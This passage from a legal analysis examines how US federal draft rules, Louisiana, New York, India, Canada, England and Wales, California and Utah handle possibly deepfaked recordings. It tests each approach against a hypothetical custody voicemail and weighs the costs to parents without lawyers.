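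Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the results in the New York case about abuse videos and the Virginia case about the call to an employer. Under the draft, the side offering the New York videos could have authenticated them in the ordinary way unless the challenger first produced evidence of fabrication. Capra's claim about the Virginia case is doubtful because Burnley had offered no evidence of a clone.

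### Rule 707 and a detector's score

Suppose the father's lawyer has a paralegal upload the voicemail to a commercial detector, which returns "86% fake". If an expert relied on that score, Rule 702 would require the father to show that the method was reliable. But he might instead offer the printout through the paralegal, who knows nothing about how the software works, or through a written certificate under Rule 902(13). It is unclear whether Rule 702 would apply then, and Rule 901(b)(9) requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the process gives accurate results. The proposed Rule 707 would require the father to show that the method was reliable even without an expert.

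After meeting on May 2, 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) that Rule 707 be published for comment. The Standing Committee agreed in June, and the comment period opened in August. The published version covered "machine-generated" evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A party offering such evidence without an expert would still have had to meet Rule 702's requirements, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

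Nobody had commented on the draft rule by the committee's meeting in November 2025. The committee held two hearings in January 2026. Five witnesses testified on January 15, and several raised concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026). The committee received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

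Many critics found "machine-generated" too broad, since emails, faxes and copies of phone data all come from machines. Others said the exception for simple instruments was vague, or feared that the rule would let lawyers present AI evidence without calling an expert. Some commenters saw no problem yet to fix, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

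Capra prepared three revised versions, and in May 2026 the members preferred the one that took a middle position. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and drops the exception for simple instruments. The proponent would have to show that the AI output will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The other two versions would have required an expert to establish reliability in every case, and one of them would also have required an expert at trial.

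The father's printout would almost certainly fail under this version. Under the explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its training data suit the people involved, whether others can reproduce the result, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. A commercial detector would have trouble meeting most of these criteria, for the same reasons as under *Daubert*.

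Under the note, a judge should also usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain. The proponent may overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by producing studies that show a low error rate. The father would need a study like the test described earlier, with 60 genuine messages sent over the same phone line. Current detectors have high and variable error rates, which suggests that many would not pass.

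Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which campaigns on court rules for companies and their defense lawyers, raised a further problem before the autumn meeting. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* questions whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Under the revised draft, the mother could still attack the score with her own expert, or upload the same file again and show the jury a different result. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. Those measures would help, but nobody could cross-examine the software about why it gave 86%.

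Rule 707 would apply only to a party who openly offers AI output. If the mother had cloned the father's voice, she would be offering the voicemail as his speech, so Rule 901(c) would apply to her exhibit and Rule 707 to his detector score. The father might also use that score as his initial evidence of fabrication under Rule 901(c), even if Rule 707 kept it from the jury. Judges can generally consider inadmissible material when deciding preliminary questions, but neither draft settles whether a score that fails Rule 707 could trigger the Rule 901(c) inquiry.

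Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, has proposed abolishing Rule 901(b)(9), which the revised Rule 707 would leave in place. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines that idea through federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Under the revised Rule 707, evidence that met the stricter requirements of Rule 702 or 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9). Abolishing the provision would also affect recordings unrelated to AI, since prosecutors use it to authenticate wiretaps by describing the equipment.

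### A change to the test for relevance

The committee advanced proposed amendments to Rule 104, which are now open for comment. The change to Rule 104(a) would not alter the lower standard for authentication. Draft Rule 901(c) would not depend on that change because it sets its own standard of proof.

The amendment to Rule 104(b) could matter more, because even a recording that is probably fake might satisfy it. At present the mother must offer enough evidence to support a finding that the father spoke, since the voicemail is relevant only if he did. The amended rule would instead require her to show that a judge or jury could reasonably find the voicemail relevant, meaning that it makes some important fact at least slightly more or less probable.

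Rule 901(a) would still require her to support her claim that the voice is the father's. But if courts adopted Johnson's literal reading of that rule, she could limit her claim to saying that the file was a message she received, and the amended Rule 104(b) would be a weaker safeguard than the current one. The committee does not discuss this possibility in its report. The amended rule would also let judges consider "common knowledge and experience" when they decide relevance, so the father's lawyer could argue that cheap voice cloning is now common knowledge.

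### Arguments for waiting and for acting

The committee is waiting mainly because few federal judges have faced a deepfake challenge. Only 15 of the 931 who answered its survey had. Several members also thought existing rules were adequate, since judges have long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, made a similar argument in a 2020 article, and Starling Lab reports that she still holds that view.

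Furman agreed that courts have handled forgery well, but he thought deepfakes were different because they are very easy to make, very hard to detect, and especially persuasive to jurors as sound or video. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*, he described an AI video on social media that portrayed him as a maniacal Nazi. The video illustrates how easy deepfakes are to make, but nobody offered it as evidence, so it shows little about their effect on trials. The difficulty of detection matters more for recordings of speech. A handwriting examiner can often find differences between a forged signature and a real one, but a good voice clone can match the speaker on the measurements that voice examiners use.

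One member emphasized that presenting fake evidence is a crime, which should deter people. But the threat of prosecution works only if somebody discovers the fake. The Kentucky mother went to jail because the father checked with a pharmacy, and a recording of a private phone call may be harder to check.

The Justice Department worried that Rule 901(c) would encourage defendants to make unfounded deepfake claims, delaying trials and forcing prosecutors to hire experts routinely. Capra answered that a bare allegation would not shift the burden. The disagreement is over whether a sworn denial would be enough to do so. If it would, the Justice Department is probably right, since a civil defendant, or a criminal defendant willing to swear, could easily trigger the inquiry.

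Another member feared that the draft would treat prosecutors and defendants differently, although the same standard applies to both today. She imagined a defendant surprising prosecutors at trial with a fake video of a cooperating witness. Capra replied that Rule 901(c) would give the government more protection than it has now, because prosecutors could offer evidence of fabrication and the defense would then have to meet the higher standard.

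Shapiro also doubted that judges would be better gatekeepers, given how hard deepfakes are to detect. Capra answered that judges see many cases and will gain experience. That is not very convincing, because judges seldom learn whether a disputed recording was genuine. The better justification for the draft is that it would make the proponent bring evidence from outside the recording.

One member raised the possibility that judges could apply the draft's approach now, without an amendment, and another pointed out that the current standard is lower. A judge who demanded more from the mother would be applying a standard that Rule 901 does not contain. The strongest argument for amending the rule is that a judge following it now could have to admit the voicemail because the mother recognized the father's voice, even if he had strong evidence of cloning.

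Furman added that state courts, which hear more family cases, often copy the federal rules. Federal delay can therefore affect courts that see such recordings more often. The federal public defender on the committee, Rene Valladares, wanted to publish the draft and use the comments to improve it. Another member objected that the committee normally publishes a rule only when it is ready to propose it, and could gather information in other ways. Mitchell urged the committee to accept Rule 901(c) immediately because an amendment takes about three years.

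As a compromise, the committee decided to refine the text and keep it ready in case the problem grew. This would save drafting time, but the draft would still have to go through publication, comment and several rounds of approval. If fakes suddenly increased, federal courts would be without the rule for at least two years.

### The Boston meeting and afterward

In May the members agreed to hear from technical experts and practicing lawyers before deciding on either rule. They planned one panel on how AI is developing and how a rule should define it, and another on what civil and criminal lawyers see in court. The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026.

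Reuters described the meeting in *OpenAI, Meta caution US judiciary about risk of deepfake evidence*. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) presented OpenAI's warning as applying to deepfake evidence in general. But OpenAI's remark on detection concerned images, so it doesn't show how well software can recognize cloned speech. It does support Capra's broader point that courts can't count on the companies that build generators to provide a reliable test for fakes.

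The meeting did not lead to a quick decision to publish. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. It attributed the difficulties to concerns about burdens on litigators, rulemaking's slow pace relative to the technology, and disagreement over how to define AI. Members and commenters had raised largely the same objections before the Boston meeting.

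The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. If Rule 901(c) went out for comment that summer, it would take effect no earlier than December 2029 under the timetable that Furman described. That would be five years after Delfino predicted in 2024 that judges would wait at least three to five years for new tools.

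## Rules in US states and other countries, 2023 to 2026

While the federal committee waited, Louisiana changed its law, and legislators and judges elsewhere drafted measures or published guidance. Their approaches differ mainly in who has to address the possibility that a recording is fake: the lawyer offering it, the party relying on it, the party challenging it or the judge. The choice matters most to people without lawyers, who seldom know how to examine a file or have the money to hire someone who does.

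### Louisiana's duty on lawyers

Louisiana's Act 250, an update of the state's civil procedure code, puts the first responsibility on the lawyer. The governor signed it on June 11, 2025, according to the Louisiana State Legislature's *HB178* (2025), and it took effect on August 1. The law firm Jones Walker calls it the first statewide framework for AI-generated evidence.

Article 371, as printed in Gulf Coast Legal Publishing's *Louisiana Code of Civil Procedure 2026, Updated Articles*, now requires lawyers to use "reasonable diligence to verify the authenticity of evidence" before offering it in court. An attorney violates the article by offering false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing that fact, if the attorney knew of it or would have known after reasonable diligence. Knowingly encouraging or producing false evidence is also a violation. A judge may punish violations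 as contempt of court, and the attorney may also face professional discipline.

The article does not list the steps that count as reasonable diligence. For the voicemail, the mother's lawyer could look at the message on the handset, make sure the mother keeps the phone, and ask the mother's carrier for the call record. A detector would add little, because a "genuine" result is weak evidence. Checking the phone and the call record would probably expose a file that the mother had generated on a laptop, since no call would match it. Those checks would not expose a clone that somebody played over a call from a borrowed phone, so the lawyer could do her duty and still offer the fake.

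A lawyer has to ask for the carrier's copy of a voicemail early. The law helps the parents mainly because Article 371 gives her a reason to ask before the father has denied anything.

The official comments create some doubt about what the duty covers. The Louisiana State Law Institute, which drafted the changes, explains in its *Civil Code and Code of Civil Procedure Comment Updates* that they concern AI used to alter an original, or to generate evidence that supposedly existed before the lawsuit. Highlighting a phrase or enlarging part of an image does not count. But the article refers to evidence altered "by any means", which would include a threat spliced into a real message with an ordinary audio editor. Comments are not part of the law in Louisiana, so the broader wording should prevail.

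Act 250 also requires a party with "reasonable suspicion" that an opponent's exhibit is fake to raise the issue at a pretrial conference or hearing, under the new Article 1551 reproduced in the Louisiana State Law Institute's *LSLI Disposition Sheet for the Code of Civil Procedure* (2025). A party who has reason to know that its own exhibit is fake must disclose that. The father could meet the reasonable-suspicion test far more easily than the test in the federal draft, because he needs only a suspicion with some basis, and it need not involve AI.

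Raising the suspicion would not change what the mother must prove, however. Article 1551 also sets no specific penalty for a father who says nothing until trial. Judges decide whether to hold a pretrial conference, and a parent asking for an urgent protective order will usually get a decision long before a conference could take place. The voicemail would therefore probably still be admitted based on the mother's recognition of the voice, though the judge would have more evidence for deciding how much weight to give it.

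No published decision appears to have applied the new duty to a recording. The nearest Louisiana case, *In re Sanctions Order of Kenney* (Marcel, 2025), concerns a lawyer whose court filings cited three cases that AI software had made up. She told the court that her staff had checked the citations against Google, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The appeals court upheld an order that she pay the other side $1,368, ordered her to take three hours of training, and referred her to the state's disciplinary office.

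The court applied Article 863, which covers signed court papers, but its reasoning could guide judges who have to interpret "reasonable diligence". It held that a lawyer must make an objectively reasonable inquiry, that good faith is not enough, and that she cannot delegate the duty. A lawyer who relied on a paralegal's word or a single detector score might fail that standard. The comparison is limited because a lawyer can quickly check a legal database to see whether a case exists, but no database can settle whether the father spoke.

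### Proof from the party offering the recording

A New York bill would put the burden on the proponent. Assembly member Vanel and several colleagues introduced it on January 9, 2025 (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the criminal procedure law*, 2025), and it was in committee a year later (BillTrack50, *NY A01338*). It will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's two-year session ends this month.

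The text published by the New York State Senate would bar evidence created wholly or partly by AI from civil cases unless independent, admissible evidence substantially supported it and the proponent established that the particular use of AI was reliable and accurate. Evidence that AI had only processed would also have to meet a test of reliability and accuracy.

These conditions suit acknowledged AI output, like a detector's score, but make little sense for the voicemail. The parents disagree about whether AI created it, and a rule for AI-created evidence applies only after the judge has settled that question. If the judge agrees with the mother that AI did not create the message, the strict test doesn't apply. If the judge concludes that the message is a clone, it is worthless as proof of what the father said, however accurately the software copied his voice.

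The provision on processed evidence could do more harm. Phones increasingly use neural networks to remove background noise from calls, so AI may have processed a genuine voicemail before it reached the server. A parent who offered it as evidence would then have to prove that unfamiliar software, possibly on someone else's phone, was reliable.

The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) from the New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence separates four kinds of evidence: acknowledged AI output, expert reports that rely on AI, recordings or images enhanced by AI, and suspected fakes. The subcommittee that studied evidence believes New York's discovery laws already require lawyers to disclose plans to use AI-generated or AI-enhanced evidence. It suggests that lawyers who don't could face sanctions, a mistrial or exclusion of the evidence.

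Disclosure rules work when a party has used AI to enhance a recording. If the mother's lawyer had used an AI tool to clean up the voicemail, the father would learn of it in time to ask for the original. The rules do little to prevent forgery, because a forger won't admit to it and the forger's lawyer may not know about it.

The committee also has sample jury instructions, including one that AI-generated evidence is not more or less reliable merely because AI generated it. That instruction is fair when the party offering the evidence acknowledges that AI generated it. In a case like the parents', jurors would need a separate explanation that a recording offered as the father's own words is not evidence of what he said if software produced it.

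New York's test for scientific evidence creates a further problem for the father. The state still follows *Frye*, a 1923 decision that federal courts also followed before *Daubert*, which requires general acceptance among scientists. A New York judge could therefore exclude results from a well-tested detector because the field had not yet accepted it. The committee may consider proposing a more flexible version of *Frye* for AI evidence. It also wants *Frye* disputes raised at least 30 to 60 days before trial, and mentions that a judge could appoint a special master, an outside person who hears the technical evidence and reports back.

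### India's certificate and hash

India already requires a certificate each time a party submits a copy of an electronic record. Under Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023, which replaced the country's Victorian-era evidence statute on July 1, 2024, the person in charge of the device and an expert must both sign it.

The certificate identifies the record and the device, describes how the record was produced, and states that the device was in regular use and working properly. The form attached to the Act has spaces for the file's hash and the method used to compute it. It lists SHA-256 and two older methods, MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. A careful expert would therefore use SHA-256.

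Like the American certificates under Rule 902, the Indian certificate shows that a copy matches its source but does not establish whether the speech was genuine when the device recorded it. The certificate could be entirely accurate even if someone used a voice clone to leave a voicemail.

India's older case law on tapes is more useful to a person who denies a recording. In *Ram Singh v. Col. Ram Singh* (1985), the Supreme Court listed conditions similar to those in *McKeever* and added that when a speaker denies the voice is his, "very strict proof" is required that it is. Under that approach, the father's denial alone would make it harder for the mother to authenticate the recording. The US Justice Department worried about giving a denial this effect, since liars can deny a recording too.

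An Indian custody judge could avoid the certificate and the strict proof. Section 14 of the Family Courts Act, 1984 lets a family court consider any material that would help it resolve the dispute, even if the ordinary rules of evidence would exclude it. The judge would probably admit the voicemail and then have to decide how much weight to give it.

### Canada's guidance for judges

Canadian law is more favorable to the party offering the evidence. According to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), the Canada Evidence Act and many provincial statutes presume that an electronic record is sound if the system storing it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specializes in electronic evidence, objects that many deepfakes would easily pass this test. The parents' case supports her, because a working voicemail system stores a cloned message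 as faithfully as a real one.

The Canadian Judicial Council's 2026 guidance addresses that gap without changing the statutes. According to Lee's summary, judges should consider doubts about a file's handling separately from doubts about its content. Logs and metadata can resolve only doubts about handling. The Council also advises judges not to treat the routine use of a system as proof of authenticity.

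The Council recommends asking who will vouch for the evidence. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" has shown only that she has a file. The mother is in a slightly better position because she can describe receiving the call, but she cannot testify from her own observation that the father was on the other end. The Council does not treat a missing witness as an automatic reason to exclude a recording, though the absence may lower the recording's weight and justify a closer look at its source.

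In response to the liar's dividend, the Council says that a party challenging a file's authenticity needs evidence too. It cites the Ontario ruling on police video in *R v Medow*, and *R v Cheng* (2025), in which another Ontario court said that the possibility of manipulation calls for care in deciding how much weight to give records. Useful evidence could include unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, a missing original, or a motive for fabricating the file.

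The father could immediately point to most of that list. The mother's exhibit is a forwarded copy, its history before it reached her lawyer is undocumented, and a parent in a custody dispute has an obvious motive. Under the American draft Rule 901(c), these points would ordinarily not be enough, because they do not suggest that generative AI was involved.

But genuine recordings often have these features too. Suppose 90% of fake voicemails and 70% of genuine ones reach a family court as forwarded copies from a parent with a motive to lie. The features are then only about 1.3 times as likely (0.90 / 0.70) in a fake voicemail as in a genuine one. They are a good reason for a judge to ask for the handset, but they would be a poor reason to disbelieve the mother if she produced it.

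The Council considers commercial detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether a recording is real. A party who relies on one should call an expert to explain its method and error rates. Judges should be careful about judging videos by eye, because later fakes may not have the flaws that exposed the videos in *Mendones*. If someone has enhanced a recording, judges should ask for the original and find out whether the software only made the sound clearer or filled in missing parts, which could change the words or the voice.

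The Council encourages parties to preserve files in their original format and disclose them early when a dispute over authenticity is likely. This advice is the most likely to affect the result in the voicemail case, since the original message contains evidence that the forwarded copy has lost. It is uncertain how civil judges will apply any of this. Mach found no reported Canadian civil ruling on an attempt to use a deepfake. Emily Hazlett, a class-action defense lawyer, warned against taking comfort from that, because a successful fake goes undetected.

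### England and Wales

English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it was not. They have done so since 2000, after Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which had required a party using computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Prosecutors benefited from this presumption in the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of branch managers, many of them on evidence from faulty accounting software.

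In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked the public whether and how to change the presumption in criminal cases. It distinguished between evidence that software generates, such as an accounting shortfall, and material that a device captures, such as messages and video. A voicemail is captured material, so a reform along those lines would probably not affect it. Even if it did, it would not help the father, because he is not complaining that the voicemail system malfunctioned.

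English courts have no special rule for deepfakes, but judges have guidance. In advice on AI first published in December 2023, senior judges reminded their colleagues that courts have always dealt with forgeries and alerted them to the challenges of deepfakes. Under rule 32.19 of the general civil rules, a party who receives a document, including a recording, is treated as accepting that it is authentic unless they serve notice by a deadline that they want it proved. They do not need evidence that it is fake to serve the notice.

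Custody cases follow separate procedural rules, under which the judge has the main responsibility. Expert evidence needs the court's permission, which the judge can give only if the evidence is necessary to resolve the case justly. The parents may share the cost of one expert. The mother would have to prove on the balance of probabilities, the English name for the preponderance standard, that the father made the threat.

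In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a judge in a children's case must treat an unproved allegation as not having happened. An English judge who thought there was a one-in-three chance that the father left the voicemail would therefore have to disregard the threat. An American judge with the same view could admit the recording, though the mother would ordinarily still have to prove any fact that a final order depended on.

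### California and Utah

California's Senate Bill 11 would have required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to review AI's effect on the admissibility of evidence by January 1, 2027 and develop any rules judges needed to handle claims that evidence was faked. The Judicial Council expected the cost of creating a rule to be minor, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026). The bill passed its final votes 37 to 0 in the Senate and 79 to 0 in the Assembly.

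Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 11 on October 13, 2025 because it would have required makers of voice- and face-cloning tools to link to a legal warning wherever a user could type a prompt. He doubted that a warning would deter wrongdoers. He mentioned the bill's evidence review in his veto message but did not object to it. LegiScan's *CA SB11* records that the Senate let the veto stand on March 2, 2026.

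The Judicial Council's existing work on generative AI doesn't appear to satisfy the bill's evidence provision, though the bill's analyst had suggested it might. Hill (2025), in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*, describes a rule on how judges and court staff may use AI, which doesn't help a judge decide whether an exhibit is fake. Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* noted that the state had not adopted evidence rules like the federal proposals, so lawyers had to rely on older authentication rules. Even if the governor had signed the bill, a judge hearing the voicemail case in 2026 would have had no new rule to apply.

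The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft" in January 2025, with changes based on the AI amendments that the federal committee was considering. The federal drafts of both rules have since stalled.

Utah does not copy federal changes automatically. Its Supreme Court left the state's expert-evidence rule unchanged after the 2023 federal amendment, and the state's rules committee paused another change until federal case law developed. According to a committee memo, Utah's policy is to put clarifications in the rule itself instead of an explanatory note. The federal Rule 707 draft leaves important details to its note, including how judges should assess whether an AI system has been properly validated, so Utah would have to write those details into its own rule or omit them.

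The federal draft of Rule 901(c) would produce the same result for the voicemail if Utah adopted it, but it would matter more there than in federal court because Utah's judges decide custody cases.

### The cost to a parent without a lawyer

The table compares what each approach would demand of the parents if neither had a lawyer, and how it would affect the voicemail.

| Place | Who has to do the work | Cost to a parent without a lawyer | Effect on the voicemail |
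|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, in force | The offering party's lawyer, and anyone who suspects a fake | Low, but the lawyer's duty disappears | Probably still admitted; better evidence if the mother has a lawyer |
| New York bill, not passed | The proponent | High if she must prove that software is reliable | None unless the judge finds that AI created or processed it |
| India, in force | The proponent | An expert's signature, unless the family court waives it | Probably admitted; the certificate does not test the voice |
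| Canada, guidance | The opponent, then the judge | Low unless someone needs an expert | Admitted, with less weight if the original is missing |
| England and Wales, existing rules | The judge, once the father disputes it | Moderate if the judge allows an expert | Ignored unless the judge finds it more likely than not genuine |
| Utah, draft | The opponent, then the proponent | High for a father with no access to her phone | Excluded only if he has evidence of AI and she cannot answer it |

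Louisiana's duty to check evidence applies only to lawyers, so it places no burden on people who represent themselves. Suppose people try to submit 100 fake recordings in its family courts, 40 of them through lawyers, and diligent checks expose half of those 40. The duty would then stop 20 fakes and leave 80. A forger could also avoid the checks by going to court without a lawyer. The separate obligation to disclose a fake exhibit applies to every party, but a dishonest parent will not comply.

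Requiring every party who offers a recording to have it certified can keep out genuine recordings and let in forgeries. A frightened parent with a genuine message may not know that she needs a certificate, while a forger who expects to win custody will pay an expert the same fee to certify the file. If the fake voice came in over a telephone call, the expert can accurately certify the recording of that call even though the voice is fake.

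Rules that leave the first questions to the judge are cheaper. A judge who follows the Canadian guidance can ask the mother to bring her phone to the hearing and play the message from it, and ask the father to bring his call records, which he can usually download for free from his carrier's website.
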